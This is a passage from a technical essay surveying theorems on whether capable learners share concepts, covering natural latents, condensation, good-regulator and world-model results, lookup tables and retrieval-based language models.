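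There is good reason to trust the result, even though Lorell calls the proof unfit for human readers. A commenter who had independently written the conjecture in Lean, without AI, linked the new proof to his version and ran a stricter checker on the combined proof. Another commenter reported an extension to any number of observables.

The constant is large enough that the bound is still useful only when the stochastic error is small. With C = 96, a stochastic error of 0.001 bits guarantees a deterministic error below 0.1 bits. The bias of Carol's coin has a stochastic error of about half a bit for each batch, because a second batch always makes the estimate slightly more precise. In that case the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with an error of at most 96 bits, although the batches share only 3.9 bits.

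The bound also applies only to the sum of the errors. A comment generated by the language model Claude Opus 5 shows why, using two correlated bits like those above and a latent that copies the first bit one time in ten and is otherwise blank. This latent has a mediation error of 0.170 bits and a redundancy error of 0.081 bits. A deterministic latent with no greater mediation error can't be constant, and any non-constant deterministic latent has a redundancy error of at least 0.811 bits, ten times as much. If the original latent copies the bit only one time in a hundred, the factor is a hundred.

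The new proof widens the set of concepts for which Alice can hope to find a translatable substitute, but it doesn't change which Bobs the guarantee covers.

### How well real systems fit the assumptions

The paper allows for errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that Alice and Bob agree *exactly* on the observables, which two trained networks never do. Part of this problem is easy to fix, because Mediator Determines Redund needs only one probability distribution, and Alice can use Bob's. If Bob's model implies that the northern and southern majorities nearly always match, then his mediator determines the majority, whatever else he and Alice disagree about. But someone has to check this for Bob's model, and a good average prediction score may not be enough if the disagreements cluster in rare situations. A similar gap between equal and nearly equal predictions arises for theorems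 on linear identifiability, which concern when two networks' internal representations are the same up to a linear map.

The assumption that the agents divide the data the same way is harder to justify. Suppose the neighbours report on two nights with unrelated weather. If the reports are divided by side of the road, whether it rained on each night is an excellent natural latent. If they are divided by night, the two groups share no information, so a constant is a perfect natural latent and rain isn't one. The concept the theorem identifies therefore depends on how the data is divided. A division by place and time may be obvious enough to people and machines that share a physical world. It is less obvious to a system that receives an unlabelled stream of numbers, and the theorem doesn't cover a learner that divides the stream differently.

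A system that predicts the future from the past satisfies the mediation condition if it predicts well. It doesn't need an explicit generative model, which few networks contain. If the system reads X1, keeps some internal state, and predicts X2 correctly from that state alone, the state contains everything in X1 that is relevant to predicting X2. The state therefore mediates between X1 and X2, even if the system's designers never intended it to have latents.

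However, the state has to include everything the system carries forward. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each later position can draw on the activations at all earlier positions, including those in the lowest layers, which still contain the words almost unaltered. The state that is certain to mediate is therefore close to a copy of the text, so a guarantee about that state amounts to a guarantee about the text. Interpretability researchers want to know about something smaller, such as one layer or one set of features. A smaller part may also mediate, but they have to test that separately.

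The theorem also treats latents as random variables in an agent's beliefs, while a network has activations, which are numbers computed from its input. Agent A's latent is rain, but a network in the same position would have something like an estimate of the chance of rain. To treat an activation as a random variable, a researcher has to choose a distribution of inputs, and every entropy in the theorem is then an average over that distribution. An error of 0.01 bits on ordinary photographs therefore puts no useful limit on the error for photographs altered to fool the network.

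### A translation that nobody can compute

A conditional entropy of zero means that a translating function exists, but it doesn't show how long the function takes to compute or how to find it.

Suppose Bob stores the northern reports encrypted with a fixed 128-bit key that is built into his machinery. Each set of reports has its own ciphertext, so the stored variable still determines X1 and still mediates, and Alice's guarantee holds in full. But an engineer who could see only the stored values, and had no better method than guessing the key, would need about ten trillion years to try every key, even at a billion billion per second. If she found the key inside Bob's machinery, she could translate at once. The difficulty of translating therefore depends on what else the engineer can inspect, which the theorem does not include.

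A milder doubt is whether low conditional entropy, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* uses to define "approximately determined", implies a function that is usually right. The paper leaves this open in a footnote. For latents with discrete values, a standard inequality of information theory shows that the best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the conditional entropy in bits. Carol's bound of 0.12 bits therefore allows errors in at most 6% of cases, though this too shows only that a good guess exists.

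This difference determines whether the theorem helps alignment plans that involve reading a concept inside a machine or pointing at it. An engineer can use the theorem to confirm that what she is looking for exists, but she still has to find the translation and run it fast enough to act on the result.

### The argument from limited bandwidth

Wentworth and Lorell open their paper by asking, among other questions, why a wide variety of minds might converge on the same concepts. They attempt an answer only in their closing discussion, and say there that the question wasn't their main focus. Because a natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, they expect that systems which predict some observables from others through a bottleneck will often represent natural latents there. Because it is also the largest redundant variable, they expect systems that must cope with the loss of any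 single input to track it too. They offer both points as intuitions, without proof.

A little arithmetic makes the bandwidth argument more precise in the exact case. If Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, then

H(Λ_B | Λ_A) = H(Λ_B) − H(Λ_A)

The left side is the information in Bob's latent that isn't in Alice's. If Bob's bottleneck can hold at most c bits, this surplus is at most c − H(Λ_A). If the bottleneck has exactly enough room for the natural latent, there is no surplus, and each latent can be translated into the other. This result covers bounded learners, with a capacity limit that anyone can state in advance. It excludes the memoriser, because a narrow bottleneck can't hold 1,000 raw coin flips.

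The weakness of the bandwidth explanation is that real bottlenecks are wide. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, passes 768 numbers from layer to layer at each position. At 16 bits each, these could hold 12,288 bits, enough for more than 750 raw tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Training may well leave most of that capacity unused, but then training would explain the convergence, rather than bandwidth. A narrow channel also doesn't guarantee that its contents are legible, since a message can be encrypted without making it longer.

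### Condensation and the cost of looking things up

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, builds efficiency into its assumptions. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and clerks answer from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it bears on, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged for any of the visitor's questions. The only goal is to fetch as little text as possible. Fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, so the equations should go in one notebook with both tags. Otherwise, a clerk would have to fetch the same material twice for a visitor who asks about both subjects.

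In the mathematical version, the questions are observables and the notebooks are latents. The *score* for a set of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of them, counting only the entropy each latent adds to those with wider tags. This score can't be lower than the entropy of the observables. A condensation is *perfect* if it reaches this minimum for every set of observables.

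Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, works out a small example. A fair coin selects animals or tools as the topic, and each of three words is then one of two options from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Each word carries 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Words 1 and 2 together contain only 3 bits, because they share the topic. To answer a question about those two words, a system that stores the raw words has to read 4 bits, because it reads the topic twice, while a system that stores the topic once, filed under all three words, reads exactly 3.

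By Eisenstat's agreement theorem, two perfect condensations of the same observables match in a sense that Gillen and Chiang (2026) describe in *A Summary of Condensation and its Relation to Natural Latents*. They bundle each latent with all the latents whose tags include its own plus others. Bundles with the same tags in the two condensations are functions of each other, so each can be translated into the other, as with two natural latents. Gillen and Chiang also show that any natural latent can serve as the top notebook of a condensation, with an error equal to the sum of its mediation and redundancy errors, and they derive the agreement between two natural latents as a special case.

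The condensation result requires both agents to organise what they know efficiently, whereas Guaranteed Translatability requires a well-behaved latent only from Alice and lets Bob store the data raw. Kirchner's raw-word system doesn't qualify for condensation because it wastes a bit. The stricter requirement brings the result closer to what people mean by shared concepts, but excludes agents that organise their knowledge badly.

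The memoriser does badly only because some visitors ask several questions at once. If each visitor asked about a single word, raw storage would use 2 bits per question, which is the minimum. Demski points out that the results rely heavily on this assumption about the visitors and on the rule for fetching notebooks, and he finds both "difficult to justify (other than via the results they're able to get)". He adds that the theory completely ignores how much computation is needed. The clerks can follow instructions of any length without penalty, so an efficient condensation could still keep its notebooks in cipher.

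Both theories need the agents to agree on their starting variables. Demski makes this point in *Condensation & Relevance* (2026), which describes the theories' common aim as getting from agreement about a few "given variables" to agreement about many abstract concepts. When Kirchner took random 12-token windows from the open web and treated each position as an observable, he found no shared concepts worth storing, and every method came within about 0.1 bits of raw storage. He blames the choice of positions as variables, since the seventh token of one random window has no particular relation to the seventh token of another.

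Some data have no perfect condensation. One example is two fair coin flips and a third bit that records whether they match. Any two of the three bits are independent but together determine the third, so all three together contain 2 bits. To reach the minimum everywhere, each of the three pairs would need a shared notebook of 1 bit, for a total of 3 bits, which is more than the data contain. Demski notes that even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible in some cases.

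Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, looks for weaker conditions on the data that would still make two agents' latents correspond. One of his difficult cases is a picture of a tree. An agent might have one latent for the tree's position and rough shape, and others for the branches. Eisenstat's one-to-one match between two agents' latents requires that the tree's shape can be recovered without looking at any particular branch. This is possible if each branch is tiny compared with the tree. But if one branch makes up a third of the tree, information about the branch is also information about the tree, so the boundary between the two latents becomes partly a matter of choice.

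Eisenstat finds the same problem in a random walk, a path whose steps go up or down by chance. One agent might summarise the path by its height at the halfway point and then at the quarters, and another by its height at slightly different points. Both choices are sensible, but the two agents' latents do not match one to one. A few of one agent's latents together approximately determine each of the other's. Eisenstat asks whether this is the best that anyone can prove, and he does not yet have a general theorem for such cases.

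Nobody seems to have tested the agreement theorem on trained networks either. Kirchner used the condensation score to compare methods for extracting features from small language models, including GPT-2 small. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder, which looks for features that are active only occasionally, closed 86% of the gap between the score for raw storage and the best possible score. But he stresses that these comparisons only rank the methods. To test the theorem, he suggests training two autoencoders from different random starts and checking whether they find the same concepts and whether those concepts are about the same tokens.

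## Theorems that hold for every sufficiently capable agent

Another family of theorems starts from what agents can do, whereas the theorems about natural latents and condensation start from what agents believe. Each theorem in this family sets a performance threshold and concludes that every agent above it contains a model of its environment, whatever the agent's internals. These conclusions have the form of a claim about every capable learner, so their significance depends heavily on what "contains a model" means.

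### The good regulator theorem

In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the paper "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator responds to disturbances to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does. In the paper, the regulator observes the system's state S and chooses a response R, and S and R determine an outcome Z. A regulator is good if the entropy of Z is as low as possible, meaning that the outcome varies as little as possible.

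Suppose a thermostat brings the room to 19 degrees on some cold days and to 20 on others. If 20 is the more common temperature over the whole year, always bringing the room to 20 on cold days would make the temperature more predictable, so this thermostat is not a good regulator. A good regulator produces a single outcome for each state. Its response to a state could still vary at random among those that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby count that as unnecessary complexity. The simplest good regulator therefore has one fixed response to each state, and this is all they mean by a model.

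The good regulator theorem shows much less than its title suggests. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (Wentworth, 2021) points out that a regulator that copies its input straight to its output would count as a model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) adds that a regulator that responds the same way to every state can also count. The regulator also sees the system's state S directly, so it has nothing to infer. By the theorem's standard, a thermostat that reliably keeps a house at 5 degrees is as good as one that keeps it at 20. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* concludes that the theorem is correct but trivial.

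Wentworth repaired it in two steps. He first let the regulator see only some evidence X about S. The best response then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities a Bayesian would assign to the possible states after seeing X. A regulator without needless variation therefore acts as if it computed the posterior and then discarded the evidence, though it may not do this internally.

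In the second step, information arrives in two parts, and a memory M carries information from the first part to the second. For example, a night nurse reads a patient's chart (X) and leaves a note (M) for the day doctor, who then learns which treatment decision she faces (Y). The note must allow the best possible decision in every case while containing as little information as possible. If two charts imply the same probabilities for the patient's condition (the same posterior), the nurse should write the same note for both. If they imply different probabilities, the notes must differ if some possible decision depends on the difference. For example, the notes must distinguish a 60% chance of infection from a 61% chance if the doctor might have to decide on a drug that is worth giving only above 60.5%. If the possible decisions are varied enough, each posterior has exactly one note, so M encodes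 the posterior.

This version does constrain what happens inside the regulator, but it covers only agents that decide optimally and store no more information than they need. It doesn't apply to an agent that stores everything it observes. Even when the theorem applies, the stored information may be encoded in a form that others can't read. The theorem also takes the system's possible states as given, so it doesn't explain where those categories come from. The original version has even less bearing on trained networks. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) describes its premises as highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings.

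### Agents that adapt to changed conditions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires robustness instead of minimal memory. The environment is a causal Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each effect given its causes. The agent sees some of the variables and makes one decision. It tries to maximise a score, called its utility, which depends on the decision and the variables. The decision must not change any variable that affects the utility, and the best decision must depend on how the environment behaves. Classification and forecasting fit this description, but a robot that moves objects doesn't.

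Someone then changes the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or adding noise to it. The agent's *regret*, the gap between its expected utility and the best possible, must be at most δ after every such change and every random mixture of changes. For almost all environments, the agent's policies then determine the causal graph and the probabilities for everything upstream of the utility. The reconstruction is exact when δ = 0. For small δ, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the reconstructed graph may lack some weak causal links. Goal length doesn't matter here because the agent decides only once.

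The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a farmer covers her crops whenever the chance of frost exceeds 50%, and the true chance is 20%. A researcher tells her that he will force a frost with probability q and otherwise leave the weather alone. The total chance of frost is q + 0.2(1 − q), which passes 50% at q = 0.375. If the farmer starts covering her crops at that value, the researcher can work out the 20%, although she never stated it. He can then force a clear sky, repeat the procedure, and compare the result with the figure for an overcast sky to see whether cloud affects frost.

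The exceptions behind "almost all" are finely tuned environments, such as one in which a variable changes only the spread of the utility and never its average. The performance requirement is a more serious restriction, because the agent has to cope with changes to every relevant variable, including ones it can't observe. The theorem also treats the ideal case in which the agent knows which change has occurred. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) removed the restriction on decisions, extending the result to agents whose actions affect their environment.

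### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues instead require the agent to succeed at many goals in one unchanging environment, a *controlled Markov process*. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the chance of moving from one state to another depends only on the current state and the action. Every state can be reached from every other through some series of actions, and the agent always sees the current state.

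A goal is a sequence of steps that the agent must complete now, at the next moment or eventually. Its depth n is the number of steps, and it may offer alternatives joined by "or". The agent passes the bar if, for every goal of depth up to n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

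For a transition with a probability of 0.3 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101. A much worse agent, with δ = 0.9, has the same bound at depth 901, so longer goals can make up for low competence. When δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. The bound is less informative for rare transitions. For a probability of 0.001, the first agent's bound at depth 101 is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an agent can meet the competence requirement without knowing much about such transitions.

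To see how the proof works, take a robot that pushes a heavy door and gets through 30% of the time. A researcher who wants to find this figure from the robot's choices gives it a goal with two alternatives:

- ring a bell, then push the door ten times and get through at most k times; or
- switch on a lamp, then push the door ten times and get through more than k times.

The robot can always return to the door for another push, so its best chance of success depends only on k and the 30%. The researcher watches only the first action, which shows which alternative the robot has chosen.

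With k = 2, the chance of at most two successes is 38% and the chance of more is 62%, so the best robot switches on the lamp. With k = 3, the chance of at most three is 65%, so it rings the bell. The researcher raises k from zero, sees the robot's choice change at 3, and estimates the probability of success as 3/10. Any true value between about 0.26 and 0.35 would have led to the same change, but with 100 pushes this range narrows to about one percentage point. More pushes also make the goal deeper, because each one adds two steps, one to reach the door and push and one for the result. The first action adds another step, so ten pushes make a depth of 21.

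The estimate is less precise for a less competent robot. With δ = 0.5, the robot could switch at 2, 3 or 4 and still meet the competence requirement, so the estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. The researcher recovers a model of the whole environment by repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome.

An agent that pursues only goals for the next moment reveals no probabilities in this way, because it needs to know only which action is most likely to bring about the desired state. If one lever opens a hatch with probability 0.9 and another with 0.8, it pulls the first, and it would do the same if the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices put no limit on any single probability, because the same choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and there the probability could have any value.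 In the door goals, by contrast, both alternatives involve the same push, so the robot's choice depends on how the push's success rate compares with a number, not with another action's success rate.

### Objections and extensions

Real agents are good at some long goals and very bad at others, so they don't meet the competence condition for every goal. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents are typically near-optimal only on certain decisive transitions. It proves that when an agent falls short of the condition, its behaviour can look just as good under a wrong model of the environment as under the true one. Its guarantees therefore concern specific transitions on which the agent does well.

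Richens and colleagues had tested a milder form of this problem on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still worked well on average. For goals of depth 50, its mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. But these agents planned with an explicit learned model, so the experiment shows only that the procedure can recover such a model from imperfect choices. It does not show that agents built without a model learn one.

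The theorem also assumed agents that never act at random and always see the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions but requires δ to be below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tosses a fair coin to choose between bell and lamp always has at least half the best possible chance of success, yet its choices reveal nothing about the door. For agents that don't act at random, the paper also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The goal "at most three successes in ten" covers 176 different orders of success and failure, but a goal with two alternatives is sufficient, such as "get through on the next push" or "fail on the next s pushes". If each push has a 30% chance of success, the robot prefers the second alternative for s = 3 and the first for s = 4, so the probability must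 be between 28% and 32%.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the result for hidden states is odder, since it covers even a robot in total darkness. The door goals have no deadline, so the robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough, and only its first choice matters. It may achieve the goal without ever finding out that it has. The theorem holds here because the goals refer to the true states. If they refer to what the robot observes, a robot in the dark can be optimal without knowing anything about the door. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem fail.

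Goyal and Yadav's 2026 conference paper, *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assumes that the environment can restart, which lets a researcher recreate a situation and probe the agent again. They recover a model of how observations follow one another. As the example of the two agents with the rain reports showed, such a model can leave the latents behind the observations completely undetermined.

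### A model in the behaviour and a model in use

All these results about goals concern what an outsider can work out from an agent's choices. Suppose the robot does no calculation and just looks up its action in a list that covers every goal and every history of events. If the entries are right, the robot meets the required standard, and the researcher can recover the 30% from the place where the entries change from "lamp" to "bell", even though the number appears nowhere in the list. The theorem holds for such a list because it places no limit on an agent's memory.

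Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also argue that a network's activations must encode the model, since the activations determine the policy. But for any one goal, the activations only have to determine one action, bell or lamp. The researcher needed the agent's choices for several goals to find the 30%, so no single set of activations has to contain it.

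An engineer could test whether a robot *uses* the number by looking for an internal variable that represents it, changing it from 0.3 to 0.4, and checking whether the robot's choices change for all goals that involve the door. For the ten-push goal, the changeover should move from 3 to 4. If the robot used the list instead, she would have to rewrite every affected entry separately. Richens and colleagues object that tests like this risk circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts sensibly to such a change must already have a causal model. That objection would be serious for a proof that assumed the adaptation, but it has less force against an experiment, which can fail, as this one would if the robot used the list.

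Part of the disagreement is about the word "model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning still "surprisingly ambiguous", since even a policy can count as implicitly containing a model. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) begin with artificial creatures that perform tasks with no apparent model. Their version of the theorem is about how an observer can interpret an agent that regulates successfully, so the model depends partly on the observer.

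The theorems also don't show that capable agents share human concepts. The researcher chose the states "at the door" and "through the door" in advance and phrased the goals in those terms. The procedure estimates the probabilities of moving between given states, but it can't reveal whether the agent divides the world into the same states. It may not even determine how the given variables are related. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. The agent does need to know this to adapt to interventions, as in the 2024 theorem.

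If the models recovered from two agents that meet the threshold are each within 0.068 of the truth, the two models are within 0.136 of each other, however differently the agents work. But this is only agreement about predictions, which the natural latent theorems assume and any two accurate forecasters share.

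## Lookup tables as capable predictors

The robot that finds its next action in a list uses a *lookup table*, which stores an answer for every possible input and returns it without further computation. Programmers use small ones to save time. *GAZP vs. GLUT* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of multiplying two whole numbers from 1 to 100. A program can calculate each product when it is needed, or it can store all 10,000 answers in advance. The table gives the same products, but its entries for 37 × 52 and 37 × 53 are unconnected. No variable inside a table is used for more than one input, so a concept such as "rain" or "tree" would play no role in it.

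### A game with 36 pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white pixels. The player moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player scores one point for each black pixel in the top half and one for each white pixel in the bottom half.

One perfect program has a separate rule for each cursor position and colour, such as "in row 1, column 1, if the pixel is white, flip it and move on", for a total of 36 × 2 = 72 rules. Another program first checks whether the cursor is in the top or bottom half, and then needs only 2 × 2 = 4 rules. Both programs score 36 points every time, but only the shorter one has a variable for "top half".

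The essay treats the longer program as a lookup table, but each of the program's rules ignores 35 of the 36 pixels. A strict lookup table would have one entry for every combination of cursor position and board, which makes 36 × 2^36 entries, or about 2.5 trillion. Each entry needs three bits to encode one of five actions, so the whole table would fit on a one-terabyte disk.

As with the robot's list, an outsider could discover the two halves by comparing the 72 rules, even though no step of the program uses the halves. A random black-and-white picture would also need exactly 72 rules, so in this format a simple goal takes as many rules as an arbitrary one.

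### What Block and Yudkowsky wanted to show

The best-known lookup table in philosophy comes from Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), which argues against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. Block imagined a team that writes down every conversation that can be typed in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. To keep that party's personality consistent, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

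When a judge types a remark, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine narrows the list to conversations that begin with those three lines, then picks and prints again in the same way. This machine meets the proposed definition of intelligence, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

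Yudkowsky's giant lookup table, the GLUT of his title, was meant to test ideas about consciousness. It stores a human brain's response to every possible series of sensations, so the body it controls writes philosophy papers about its inner life. Yudkowsky asked where such a table could have come from. He argued that if someone computed the entries from a description of a human brain, the table is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end. He didn't think the table itself would be conscious, even if someone had drawn it by luck from a bin of random tables.

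Neither of them was writing about convergence, but their tables refute the every-learner reading if it means that all capable learners *use* the same concepts. A complete and correct table predicts capably without summarizing anything. A defender could argue that the concepts can still be translated, since anyone who has the table's input can compute "top half" from it. But the translation works in only one direction, as it does for the agent in the natural latent theorem that keeps a raw copy of its data.

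*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that his machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. This dispute doesn't affect convergence claims, because a capable predictor only has to predict accurately.

### How fast tables grow

Block himself raised the objection that the table would be too large. He took an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words, assumed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed 100 sentences for an hour's conversation. That gives 10^1500 conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. If the team stored only one reply to each remark, so that only the judge's 50 remarks could vary, there would still be 10^750. The table would be too large even with a small vocabulary. Yudkowsky calculated that conversations of 20 ten-word remarks in Basic English, which has 850 words, would need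 7.6 × 10^585 entries.

Block answered that his machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a definition. The same answer works against the every-learner reading but not against the bounded-learner reading, because the machine would need an unrealistic amount of memory.

Tables for a language model's task grow just as quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible contexts of 20 tokens (about 15 English words). The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. At two bytes per answer, a table for three-token contexts takes 250 terabytes, and one for five-token contexts takes 625 billion terabytes. A billion times as much storage would add fewer than two tokens of context, so the exact storage limit hardly matters. Wentworth's word "exponentially" is therefore justified for pure tables.

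Most of those contexts are gibberish, so a predictor of real text doesn't need entries for them. But Block had already kept just one in 10^15 of the grammatical sentences, and this only halved the exponent.

However, the bounded-learner reading excludes lookup tables only if the range of situations is rich enough to make them too large. The complete table for the pixel game fits on a disk, and so does the four-rule program. A claim that covers such narrow tasks is therefore false for any size limit above a terabyte. Wentworth can accept this, because he expects convergence only among fairly general systems.

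### Did whatever filled the table have the concepts?

Yudkowsky's question about where a lookup table came from suggests a defence of the claim that convergence covers every capable learner. A table that predicts well is too improbable to arise by chance, so some process must have filled it in correctly. That process must have used the abstractions, so the table isn't a real exception.

The point about chance is sound. Each rule in the 72-rule program is either "flip and move on" or "just move on", so someone choosing at random would get all 72 right about once in 5 × 10^21 attempts. They would get the four-rule program right once in 16 attempts.

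The process that filled an accurate lookup table may not have used the abstractions. For each situation in the pixel game, someone could play two games that differ only in one flip and record whichever action led to the higher score. This would take an enormous number of games but no notion of halves. Similarly, a harbour gauge can fill a table with past tides. The table is accurate because it records measurements of the sea, and nobody involved needs a concept of the moon's pull. Yudkowsky's argument is more persuasive for papers about consciousness because, as he says, tracing such talk to its source generally leads to someone conscious.

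Even when the process that built a lookup table used the abstractions, the table doesn't contain them. If Block's machine prints a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it, and an engineer who opens the machine will find only the stored line. Block said the machine would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it. Appealing to the table's origin might support a claim about how capable predictors come to exist, but the every-learner reading covers them regardless of their history.

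### Is a table a learner at all?

Another defence is that a table can only repeat the answers stored in it. A learner has to handle new cases, so claims about learners needn't cover tables.

A complete table has an entry for every input that can occur, so it never has to handle a new case, but it goes out of date if the world changes. Block acknowledged that his machine couldn't discuss the latest news, but replied that an intelligent castaway couldn't either. A language model can't discuss events after its training ends either, unless someone gives it newer text.

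The defence is stronger against tables that a system fills from its own experience. A player would need about 2.5 million games of a million steps each to meet all 2.5 trillion situations in the pixel game. Five trillion tokens of text contain at most 5 × 10^12 of the 10^94 possible 20-token contexts. The system therefore needs a rule for inputs that have no entry, and any useful rule treats some inputs as alike, for example by giving the same answer to all contexts that end in the same four words. Such a rule summarises its input and drops information, so a table that uses one has begun to abstract. The question is then whether other learners would use the same summaries.

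### Predictors that search stored text

Block suggested that a limited stock of conversations, together with some simple tricks, might match the performance of an ordinary, easily distracted person. Engineers have since built practical systems that resemble his machine. An *n-gram model* predicts the next token by counting what followed the previous n − 1 tokens in a collection of text. Traditional versions rarely used an n above 5. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit with a system that finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the stored text and counts what came next. The system needs only the text and a sorted index, which take up 10 terabytes for 1.4 trillion tokens. A table of five-token counts for the same text would take up 28 terabytes.

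Liu and colleagues tested the system, which had 360 billion tokens of stored text, on new human-written documents. It gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a five-token model. The figure rose above 75% when at least 15 tokens of context matched the stored text, but the median match was only six tokens long. The system was good at completing common phrases and long words such as "hippopotamus", but worse at recalling facts, such as which name comes next, probably because it uses too little of the context.

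The system reached the 47% without a neural network, which is impressive given that it treats contexts as similar only when they end in the same words. But it gives zero probability to any token that never followed the matched words, and one such token in the test makes its average loss infinite. Liu and colleagues therefore measured loss only after mixing its probabilities with those of a neural network.

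They reported *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. For Llama-2 70B, a 70-billion-parameter network, the mixture reduced perplexity from 4.59 to 3.96. In preliminary trials, though, the mixture sometimes inserted irrelevant tokens when generating text, and Liu and colleagues did not consider it ready to replace neural models.

Nearest-neighbour language models use a better measure of similarity, but it comes from a trained network. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, ran a trained transformer over 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each position, they stored some of the network's activations together with the next word. Given a new context, the system finds the 1,024 stored sets of activations closest to the current ones and combines a prediction based on the words that followed them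 with the network's own prediction. If the network represents "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" similarly, a search for one will find the other, even though they end in different words.

This reduced perplexity on validation text by 1.9, from 17.96 to 16.06. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed in an n-gram model instead, perplexity fell by only 0.2. Most of the improvement therefore depended on how the network represented similarity between contexts. The stored text also mattered a great deal, since a network trained on 100 million tokens that could search 3 billion reached a perplexity of 13.73, better than the 15.17 of a network trained on all 3 billion. But because the search uses the network's representation, a larger store adds facts without changing the system's ontology.

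Better perplexity also doesn't guarantee better performance on other tasks. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, added a store of 610 million tokens to Llama-2 7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.63 to 9.74, but the score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 14.83% to 12.05%. Most other losses on reasoning tasks were smaller, and a few scores rose.

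Another test guaranteed that the correct answer was among the retrieved words. On questions that require facts from more than one passage, this raised accuracy from about 25% to about 50%. Without this guarantee, retrieval had trouble with the same kind of question. For example, when asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*, the system retrieved only actors from *Stargate SG-1*.

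### Tables inside networks

In 2026, several groups were building lookup tables into the networks themselves. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents Engram, a module developed at Peking University and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Engram uses the last few tokens to find rows in a large table. The rows contain lists of numbers learned in training rather than answers. The network compares these numbers with its current activations, suppresses them if they don't fit the context, and otherwise adds them in. A separate row for every possible sequence of tokens would take too much space, so a formula assigns the sequences to a fixed number of rows, and unrelated phrases sometimes share one.

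Cheng and colleagues kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed, and varied a lookup table's share of the parameters left idle at each token. A share of 20–25% worked best. In the larger of two models, it reduced the loss from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109, or by less than 1%. With a share of about 60%, the models did about as well as with no table, and with larger shares they did worse. Cheng and colleagues concluded that when the share is that large, "memory cannot replace computation."

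Related designs gave similarly modest gains. *Lngram* (2026) reports improvements of 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points on three tests for a model with about 2 billion parameters. *NGM* (2026) lists several other models with learned lookup memories, and builds its own memory from the network's existing token representations without extra training. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) notes that errors in the retrieved rows can spread through the later layers to the final prediction.

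In all of these systems, later layers still have to process what the table returns, so whether two such systems share concepts depends largely on their networks. But the table may change where in the network a concept appears. Cheng and colleagues found that with Engram, the early layers don't have to piece together familiar names and phrases, which leaves more layers for the rest of the task. A network with a table might therefore form the same concept at a different depth than one without, and a researcher who compared them layer by layer could miss the match.

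## Solomonoff inductors and predictors that simulate physics

Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It learns from data, handles new inputs and favours short explanations, yet it may have no concept of a tree. A defender of convergence can't dismiss it, as they can a lookup table, for only repeating stored answers.

### How the method works

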